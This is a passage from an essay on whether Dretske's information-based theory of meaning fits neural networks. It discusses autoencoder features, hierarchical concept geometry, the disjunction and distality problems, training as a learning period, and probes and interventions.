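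A heavy enough penalty can also make the general feature replace the specific ones. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, worked out when this happens for a family such as apple, banana and pear. In their model, each fruit has a shared "fruit" direction plus a perpendicular part of its own with length α. Suppose k fruits are present and each active latent costs λ. Using a latent for each fruit costs kλ and leaves no error. Using only the shared direction costs λ, plus an error of α²k. The shared direction is therefore at least as cheap when

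λ ≥ α²k / (k − 1)

If two fruits are present and α² is 0.25, the threshold is 0.5. If only one is present, the shared direction never gives a lower loss. Above the threshold, the latents as a whole lose information, unlike in the dog example. They still encode how many fruits are present, but not which ones.

The switch occurred within 15% of the predicted threshold in all 30 simulated settings. Zhang and colleagues then examined autoencoders for the small language model Pythia-160m, using word families they had not used to develop their measure. How strongly the autoencoders favoured the general direction over the specific ones varied across families roughly as the theory predicted, with correlations of about 0.61 in layer 6 and 0.91 in layer 11.

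### The geometry of broader and narrower concepts

Researchers have also looked for broader and narrower concepts in the activations themselves. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) describes a proposal by Park and colleagues that a narrower concept keeps the direction of the broader one and adds a perpendicular refinement. If p is the list of numbers for "dog" and q is the refinement that makes a dog a retriever, then the list for "retriever" is p + q.

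This arrangement would let one layer keep information and make it available in digital form at the same time. A weighted sum that uses p as its weights gives

p·(p + q) = p·p

because p and q are perpendicular. The result is the same for every breed. If it is different for everything that isn't a dog, the sum carries "dog" in digital form, while the whole list still carries the breed.

Measurements roughly fit the pattern. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) reports an average cosine of about 0.72 between a broader concept and a narrower one, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. The refinement was almost exactly perpendicular to the broader concept. If the pattern held exactly, a cosine of 0.72 would make the refinement nearly as long as the broader concept's list, so narrowing a concept changes it substantially.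 Refinements for two concepts under the same heading, such as two kinds of mammal, had a cosine of about −0.30, so they pointed partly away from each other.

The pattern needs few dimensions. According to *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification* (2026), which applies the geometry to images, a hierarchy of depth L with b branches at each point needs at least L + b − 1 dimensions, which is 14 for a depth of 5 and 10 branches.

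But these are averages, and real refinements are only approximately perpendicular. The weighted sum for a retriever would differ slightly from the sum for a poodle, and if such differences count, the sum also carries information about the breed. The original evidence was also narrow. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) notes that Park and colleagues studied only the final layer, which scores possible next tokens, and only concepts that fit in a single token. Their method could not represent the fact that Babe Ruth was a baseball player.

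Nava and Wyart showed that the geometry can arise without any mechanism designed for hierarchies. Words close together in a tree of concepts tend to appear near each other in text. If this tendency weakens steadily with distance in the tree, the main directions of variation among the lists of numbers that represent the words separate broad groups first and narrower ones later. For a small tree of organisms, one direction separates plants from animals, and the next ones separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. Nava and Wyart found this order in Gemma 2B and in word2vec, a much simpler method of assigning numbers to words. The geometry is therefore evidence that information about broader and narrower concepts is easy to extract, but not that the model uses a "dog" direction to classify anything.

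### What could settle the choice of signal

The features an autoencoder finds depend a great deal on the investigator's choices. Leask and colleagues compared autoencoders for GPT-2 with between 768 and 98,304 latents. Some latents in the larger ones captured information the smaller ones missed, while others only represented the same information differently. When they trained another autoencoder on the directions of a large one, a latent for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for science, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital "E", among others. They concluded that no single size gives a complete list of indivisible features, and advised researchers to choose a size that suits the task. On this view, whether there is a separate signal for retrievers depends partly on how many latents the investigator chose to train.

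Philosophers of representation suggest a way to limit this freedom. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) reports a common requirement that a system must exploit a relation between a state and the world, using the state because of the information it carries. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) similarly says a causal theory of content has to consider what a representation does within the larger system. Both papers are about what gives a state its content, but the same test can help to choose a signal, which should be something that a later process responds to.

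The whole layer passes this test, because the next layer computes its weighted sums from all of it. So does the printed word, which is often all that a user or another program receives. To test a single feature, researchers have to intervene on it and see what changes. In the "short" experiment, the part of the latent along the "S" direction changed the model's answer, so the evidence favours that direction over the latent that researchers had labelled "begins with S". Zhang and colleagues found that adding a general direction to a layer of Pythia-160m raised the scores of words for the general category, and that reversing the direction reversed the effect. Adding a specific direction from the same family had about the same effect, so their evidence supports a group of related directions rather than one latent within it.

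This gives a reason to choose one signal over another, but the choice still depends on the question. The relevant signal is the label if the question is what a user can learn from a classifier, and the whole layer if the question is what the next layer could use. The most specific information in the label can differ from that in the layer even when people agree on how the network works.

The way the network works gives the least support to reading a latent as on or off. This reading looks most like Dretske's digital form, since it turns a varying strength into "dog" or "no dog". But the autoencoder's threshold is usually not part of the network under study, and that network's later layers respond to differences in strength. A rectifying unit does have its own threshold at zero, but above that its output still varies in strength.

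## Whether the most specific information is what a state means

Suppose researchers have agreed on a signal in a network and found that it carries in digital form the information that a picture shows a dog. That signal never occurs for a picture of a fox, because information is always true. But beliefs can be false, as when someone takes a fox for a dog and believes that it is a dog. If foxes sometimes produce the same state in her as dogs do, the state carries only the information that the animal is a dog or a fox. If that were what she believed, her belief would be true. Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem, and it faces any theory that identifies what a state means with the information it carries.

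### What a type of state developed to carry

Dretske's answer was to separate a type of state from its particular instances. His example is a map, on which a patch of blue ink means that there is water at that place because mapmakers use blue ink to pass on that information. If a careless mapmaker puts a blue patch on dry land, the patch carries no information about water, but it still means water because it belongs to a type of mark used to show water.

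Nobody assigns functions to brain states, so Dretske used learning to explain how they get their meaning. To teach a child what a bird is, an adult shows her birds and other things and tells her when she is right. The child gradually develops a type of brain state that occurs when she sees a bird, whatever its colour or position. During the lessons, this type of state acquires the semantic content "this is a bird", which is the most specific information it carries. Later instances have the same content whether or not they carry that information. If the child then sees an aeroplane and says "bird", she falsely believes that it is a bird.

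Dretske also had to explain which of several nested pieces of information a child responds to when she learns to recognize water. All water contains oxygen, so every signal that something is water also carries the information that it contains oxygen. Dretske proposed testing her with things that contain oxygen but are not water, such as rust or air. If she doesn't call them water, she has not learned to respond to oxygen. In his view, her concept depends on which properties of the signals cause her response. He allowed that a young child's concept may only approximate the adult one and become more accurate later.

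This test uses an experiment to settle a question that the ranking of information settles by definition. But the test runs into a problem with the aeroplane case. The child says "bird" when we show her an aeroplane, so something that birds and some aeroplanes have in common causes her response. By the standard that ruled out oxygen, she has learned to respond to birds or aeroplanes, so her answer was true.

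### Fodor's objection

Fodor's objection, which Chater illustrated with wax apples, also applies to the lessons. Perhaps no aeroplane flew past while the child was learning, but one would have produced the same state if it had. This possibility matters on Dretske's account because information depends on laws, not on which cases happen to come up. The state therefore carried only the information "bird or aeroplane", even during the lessons.

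Fodor's argument also makes it hard to say when learning ends. Dretske needs it to end at some point, because an aeroplane that triggers the state during learning helps to determine the state's content, while one that triggers it afterwards counts as a mistake. But people keep refining their concepts for years, and Chater calls the division between learning and later use rather artificial. He adds that children come across wax apples as often as adults do, so a parent who mistakes one for a real apple might permanently damage a child's concept of an apple.

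Dretske could reply that aeroplanes were not a real possibility during the lessons, just as a broken spring is not a real possibility for a sound gauge. He said that teachers take special care to provide clear signals. Ryder (2009), in *Problems of representation II*, a survey of theories of content, explains why this reply is hard to make precise. Recognising a tuba may take good light, but recognising a star takes darkness, so we can't list the right conditions for learning until we know what the state means, which the theory was supposed to tell us.

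Another reply is that Fodor's argument leaves out the teacher's corrections. If an aeroplane had appeared, the child would have said "bird" and the teacher would have corrected her. After enough corrections, she would have developed a different state that aeroplanes did not trigger. This seems a fair point about lessons with a competent teacher. But it makes the child's concept depend on what the teacher means by "bird", and Dretske was trying to explain meaning without assuming that anyone's words or thoughts already had it.

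Fodor's own solution relies on how a thought's causal links depend on one another, not on learning or specificity. As Ryder explains it, a carrot can make someone think of a pencil only because it looks like one. If pencils didn't cause pencil thoughts, carrots wouldn't either, but pencils would still cause them if carrots looked quite different, so the thought is about pencils. Critics have produced many counterexamples, such as a blow to the head, which might cause a pencil thought without depending on pencils in this way. Fodor replied that he had given only a sufficient condition for meaning, so some meaningful states may not satisfy it.

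### Visible dogs

Chater pointed out that a state can also fail to occur when it should. People don't notice every dog, because some are behind fences, too far away or in the dark. When the state does occur, it therefore carries the more specific information that there is a visible dog here. If a state meant the most specific information it carries, nobody could believe simply that there is a dog. The lookout who sometimes dozed off raises the same difficulty. Chater called this the detectability problem, and used ferrets as his example.

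Dretske had replied to a related objection from the philosopher Barry Loewer by pointing out that people can learn that something is a dog in countless ways, such as by seeing it, hearing it bark or being told about it. If all these routes lead to the same state, the state doesn't carry the information that the dog is visible, because the dog might have been audible instead. A metal detector has only one route, so its wail always carries the information that the metal is large enough and near enough to set it off.

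Chater accepted that a state that can be reached by many routes doesn't carry information about any particular one. But whatever the route, the state still carries the information that someone has detected the dog. This is more specific than the information that there is a dog, because there are always dogs that nobody has detected. If we treated facts about detection as irrelevant to content, no state could have the content "I have detected a dog", although people plainly have such beliefs.

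One could also limit the theory to beliefs about a thing already in view, such as "this is a dog", as Dretske did with his account of knowledge. The animal would then have to be visible for someone to have the belief, but its visibility would not be part of the belief's content. This deals with dogs behind fences, but not with a dog that someone sees clearly and mistakes for a fox. As long as she can make that mistake, her "dog" state carries the more specific information that the animal is one of the dogs she can recognise.

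Chater proposed treating the list of possible states as a standard that a system should meet. A person's "dog" state should occur when and only when there is a dog. Overlooking a dog and mistaking a fox for one are then both faults in the person, and neither changes what the state means. The earlier definitions can then handle both kinds of error, but something has to set the standard. Chater thought it very hard to say what could set it for a brain state, since no designer chose the state's purpose.

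### Near and far causes

A state that carries information about a thing also carries information about every step between the two. A fuel gauge's needle depends on the current in a wire as well as on the fuel. When someone sees a bird, her state depends on the light reaching her eye, the pattern on her retina and the bird. Ryder uses the term "distality problem" for the task of explaining why her state is about the bird rather than the light or the retinal pattern.

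Choosing the most specific information makes this problem worse. In the case of the bell that sometimes fails to ring, the nearer cause, the ringing, ranked above the button press. By the same reasoning, a person's perceptual state would be about her retina.

Dretske's answer appealed to perceptual constancy. Because a ring looks circular at many different angles, the experience of its shape carries the information that the ring is circular but no information about which image is on the retina. In this sense, the content is about the ring rather than the retinal image, which is the nearer cause of the experience.

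The experience still guarantees that the image is one of those that produce it. If there are ten such images, the experience carries the information that one of the ten is present, which is at least as specific as the information that the ring is circular. Fodor argued that nobody could complete such a list for beliefs, because almost any pattern of stimulation could make someone believe that a tuba is nearby, including a report in any language she understands. He thought that an endless list could not be part of a law of nature, and so could not be what a belief is about. Ryder accepts this for beliefs that draw on background knowledge, but not for fixed perceptual responses, where the list may well be complete.

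### From information to function

Dretske's 1986 paper *Misrepresentation* discusses marine bacteria that contain tiny magnets. In the northern hemisphere, the magnets point the bacteria downwards, away from the surface water, whose oxygen would kill them. A bar magnet held nearby can make the bacteria swim up into that water and die. If the function of their own magnets is to indicate where there is water without oxygen, the magnets have misrepresented its location, but if their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, they have worked perfectly. Dretske thought that nothing about such a simple organism settles which function its magnets have.

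He argued that an organism has a clearer function if it can detect the same thing in several ways and learn new ones. The list of nearer causes then keeps changing, and only the distant thing remains connected with the state. *Naturalizing Semantics* argues that this appeal to learning and to a meaning that stays constant over time still does not make misrepresentation possible.

Dretske's book *Explaining Behavior* (1988) gave reward a larger role. Rupert (2018), in *Representation and mental representation*, illustrates this later view with someone who sometimes mistakes horses for cows. Both animals trigger the same state in her, and it sometimes leads her to fetch a milking stool. This works only if the animal is a cow, and only success strengthens the link between the state and fetching the stool. Cows therefore explain why the state came to control this behaviour, and the state acquires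 the function of indicating cows. When a horse later triggers it, it misrepresents the horse as a cow.

This is a large change from the 1981 theory, which required the state to carry the information that something is a cow at some point during learning. On the later view, the state may never have carried that information, because horses could trigger it all along. Its meaning depends instead on which of the things it responded to made the behaviour successful. This also gives Dretske a better answer to Fodor, since a horse would have triggered the state during learning but would not have given milk.

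But every cow that rewarded her was also visible and cast an image on her retina. Ryder describes a similar difficulty with frogs, which have nerve cells that respond to flies. Flies, small nourishing objects and small dark moving spots could all help explain why natural selection favoured these cells. The history of success rules out some candidates, such as horses, but not those that were present every time the behaviour worked.

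### Control of behaviour

The later theory also develops a condition that Dretske had already placed on beliefs, that their content must help to control what the system does. He borrowed the philosopher David Armstrong's phrase that beliefs have a hand on the steering wheel. A state with content can cause behaviour without its content playing any part. An opera singer's words have a meaning, and their sound may break a glass, but the meaning has nothing to do with why the glass breaks. As Rupert explains, Dretske needed to show that content makes a difference, even though the physical properties of a brain state seem enough to produce any movement.

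His solution was to distinguish what triggers a movement from what explains why the trigger produces that movement. The physical state triggers the person's walk across the barn. The fact that this state indicated cows explains why it now leads her to fetch a milking stool and not a saddle.

Aydede and Güzeldere hold that a state is conceptual only if it is connected with behaviour. They think that sensory states normally affect behaviour only indirectly, by supplying information to concepts. They also point out that people use concepts of things that are absent, as in remembering or daydreaming. A state that occurs while someone daydreams about a dog carries no information that there is a dog nearby. If it is still about dogs, that is because of something else, such as how the person acquired the concept and what role it plays in her thinking.

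### Training as a learning period

Training a neural network looks a lot like the learning Dretske described. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) compares it with natural selection, because training favours weights that reduce the network's errors, much as evolution favours traits that help an organism survive. The function of an arrangement of weights would then be the part it plays in reducing errors. Training a simple classifier also has a definite end, when engineers stop adjusting the weights.

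We can use four small networks to test how far this determines what a state means. In each of them, a picture produces two activations in the last hidden layer. The first, d, is 1 if there is a dog in the picture and 0 if there isn't. The second, g, is 1 if there is grass and 0 if there isn't. The networks print "dog" under different conditions:

- Network A: d is at least 0.5.
- Network B: g is at least 0.5.
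- Network C: d + g is at least 0.5.
- Network D: d + g is at least 1.5.

All the training pictures show either a dog on grass or an empty beach.

| Picture | Used in training | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog on grass | Yes | Dog | Dog | Dog | Dog |
| Empty beach | Yes | No dog | No dog | No dog | No dog |
| Dog on a beach | No | Dog | No dog | Dog | No dog |
| Empty lawn | No | No dog | Dog | Dog | No dog |

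None of the four networks makes errors in training. If we take the output "dog" to mean whatever would have triggered it, as Fodor does, then it means "dog" in network A, "grass" in B, "dog or grass" in C and "dog on grass" in D. On that reading, no network ever prints a falsehood. But an engineer would say that B is wrong about both new pictures and C and D are each wrong about one.

Network B has learned a shortcut, a property that went with the right answer in training but needn't do so elsewhere. Dretske's later theory seems to leave the meaning of B's output open, for the same reason as with the bacteria. Training favoured B's response because it tracked grass, and tracking grass worked because every training picture with grass also had a dog. We could say that the output has the function of indicating dogs, which it does badly, or of indicating grass, which it does well.

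Engineers can reduce this uncertainty by including the equivalent of rust and air in the training pictures. If we add 10 dogs on beaches to 1,000 of the original pictures, networks B and D mislabel 10 of 1,010 pictures, or about 1%, while A and C make no errors. Adding some empty lawns rules out C as well. But some other property will always be present exactly when dogs are in the training pictures.

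One such property is the label itself. If the people who labelled the pictures took some foxes for dogs, a network that copies their mistakes makes fewer training errors than one that recognises only real dogs. Training then favours a response to whatever the labellers would call a dog. The credit-scoring network in Cappelen and Dever's *Making AI Intelligible* (2021) raises the same issue. Its designers trained it to match the scores that human assessors had given to millions of earlier customers. Cappelen and Dever start from the thought that this history makes the network's outputs about risk, but it also fits the view that an output of 550 means only that an assessor would have given the customer 550.

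For language models, it is less clear which training we should count. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) uses training to determine what counts as success. Most models first learn to predict the next token, and many are then trained further with rewards for answers people prefer. A state that helped to predict the word "rain" may have acquired the function of indicating which word comes next or, if information about the weather improved the predictions, what the weather is like. Later training might give the same state a different function. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, observes that these separate stages make it harder to say which task a model's states serve.

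The argument from many routes does little to show that an image classifier's output "dog" means dog rather than a pattern of pixels. The classifier detects dogs only through pixels, and the set of pixel patterns that make it print "dog" is fixed after training. Its output therefore always carries the information that the picture has one of those patterns, which is a nearer cause of the output than any dog. A system that takes in both pictures and text and continues to learn is closer to what Dretske had in mind.

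Some philosophers doubt that a history of learning can produce meaning. Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, argues that Dretske's learning period assumes what it should explain, because a system can acquire the function of responding to an indicator only if it already has a suitable causal organisation. This argument seems hasty to me, because a network with random weights already has connections that training can strengthen, and we need not assume that its activations mean anything yet. Wu also requires that a mistake count as a failure within the system's own organisation, not just to an observer. This is a more serious problem for a classifier whose training has ended, because it may have no way to detect its mistake when it labels an empty lawn as a dog.

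Others think that relying on history makes meaning depend too much on the past. *The Concept of Representation in ML* discusses Donald Davidson's story of Swampman, in which lightning happens to create an exact copy of a man. Swampman has no history, so on a theory like Dretske's his thoughts are about nothing, although he behaves just like the original. The same would be true of a network whose weights matched a trained network's exactly by accident. The philosopher Nicholas Shea accepts this result for a system that has only just come into existence, but thinks its states can acquire content once it interacts with its surroundings and learns from success and failure.

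### Probes and interventions

A linear probe may find information that the network never uses. All four small networks have the same hidden layer, from which a probe can tell with perfect accuracy whether the picture contains grass. Yet network A does not use this information. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes a probe's result as an upper limit on the relevant information a model could use. Some of what a probe finds may also be accidental. *The Concept of Representation in ML* reports a recent proof by Gröger and colleagues that larger models offer more chances for activations to match a property by coincidence.

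To find out what a network uses, researchers change its activations and see how the output changes. Suppose the picture shows a dog on grass. If we set g to 0, network A still prints "dog", but B switches to "no dog". If we set d to 0 instead, A switches and B does not. Network C keeps printing "dog" after either change, because either activation is enough. Someone who made only one change at a time might conclude that C uses neither. *Analyzing Semantic Faithfulness of Language Models via Input Intervention on Question Answering* (2022) describes amnesic probing, which applies the same idea to language models by removing grammatical information from their hidden states.

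In their review *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) distinguish between whether a state carries information, whether that information is useful and in a usable format, and whether the system uses it. In one experiment they discuss, monkeys judged which way a field of dots was moving. Many parts of the visual system may carry information about the direction, but altering activity in one particular area changed the monkeys' judgements. The review also reports evidence that brains do not use all the information researchers can decode from them.

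Interventions can also help to identify mistakes. Harding proposes that a pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses this information for its task, and the pattern could misrepresent the property. She imagines that BERT, an early language model, wrongly classifies the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. The model may have represented "waltzes" as a verb. To test this, researchers could change the activations that a probe classifies as "verb" until the probe classifies them as "noun". If the model then classifies the sentence as grammatical, this is evidence that the original activations misrepresented the word.

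This is perhaps as close as current methods come to finding a false belief in a network. The evidence is that later layers used the activations to process the sentence as if "waltzes" were a verb. Dretske's original definition of information does not allow for such mistakes.

Some philosophers who work on language models leave error out of their criteria for representation. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that misrepresentation does not explain anything by itself. It also objects that Harding's criteria apply only relative to a task, which makes claims about what a model represents less general. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) still requires that the model use the representation, but finds a separate misrepresentation requirement redundant for its purposes. A theory of belief must still allow for false beliefs somehow.

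Knowing that a system uses a state doesn't tell us exactly what the state means. Baker and colleagues discuss a part of the human brain that responds to faces and might also respond to electrical sockets that look like faces. If information alone determined meaning, its activity would mean "face or socket". If its task is to identify other people, its response to a socket is a mistake, but the researcher has to assume that this is its task. Scientists have known for decades which part of a frog's brain responds to small moving spots and makes the frog snap at prey, but they still disagree about whether its activity represents a spot, a fly or food.
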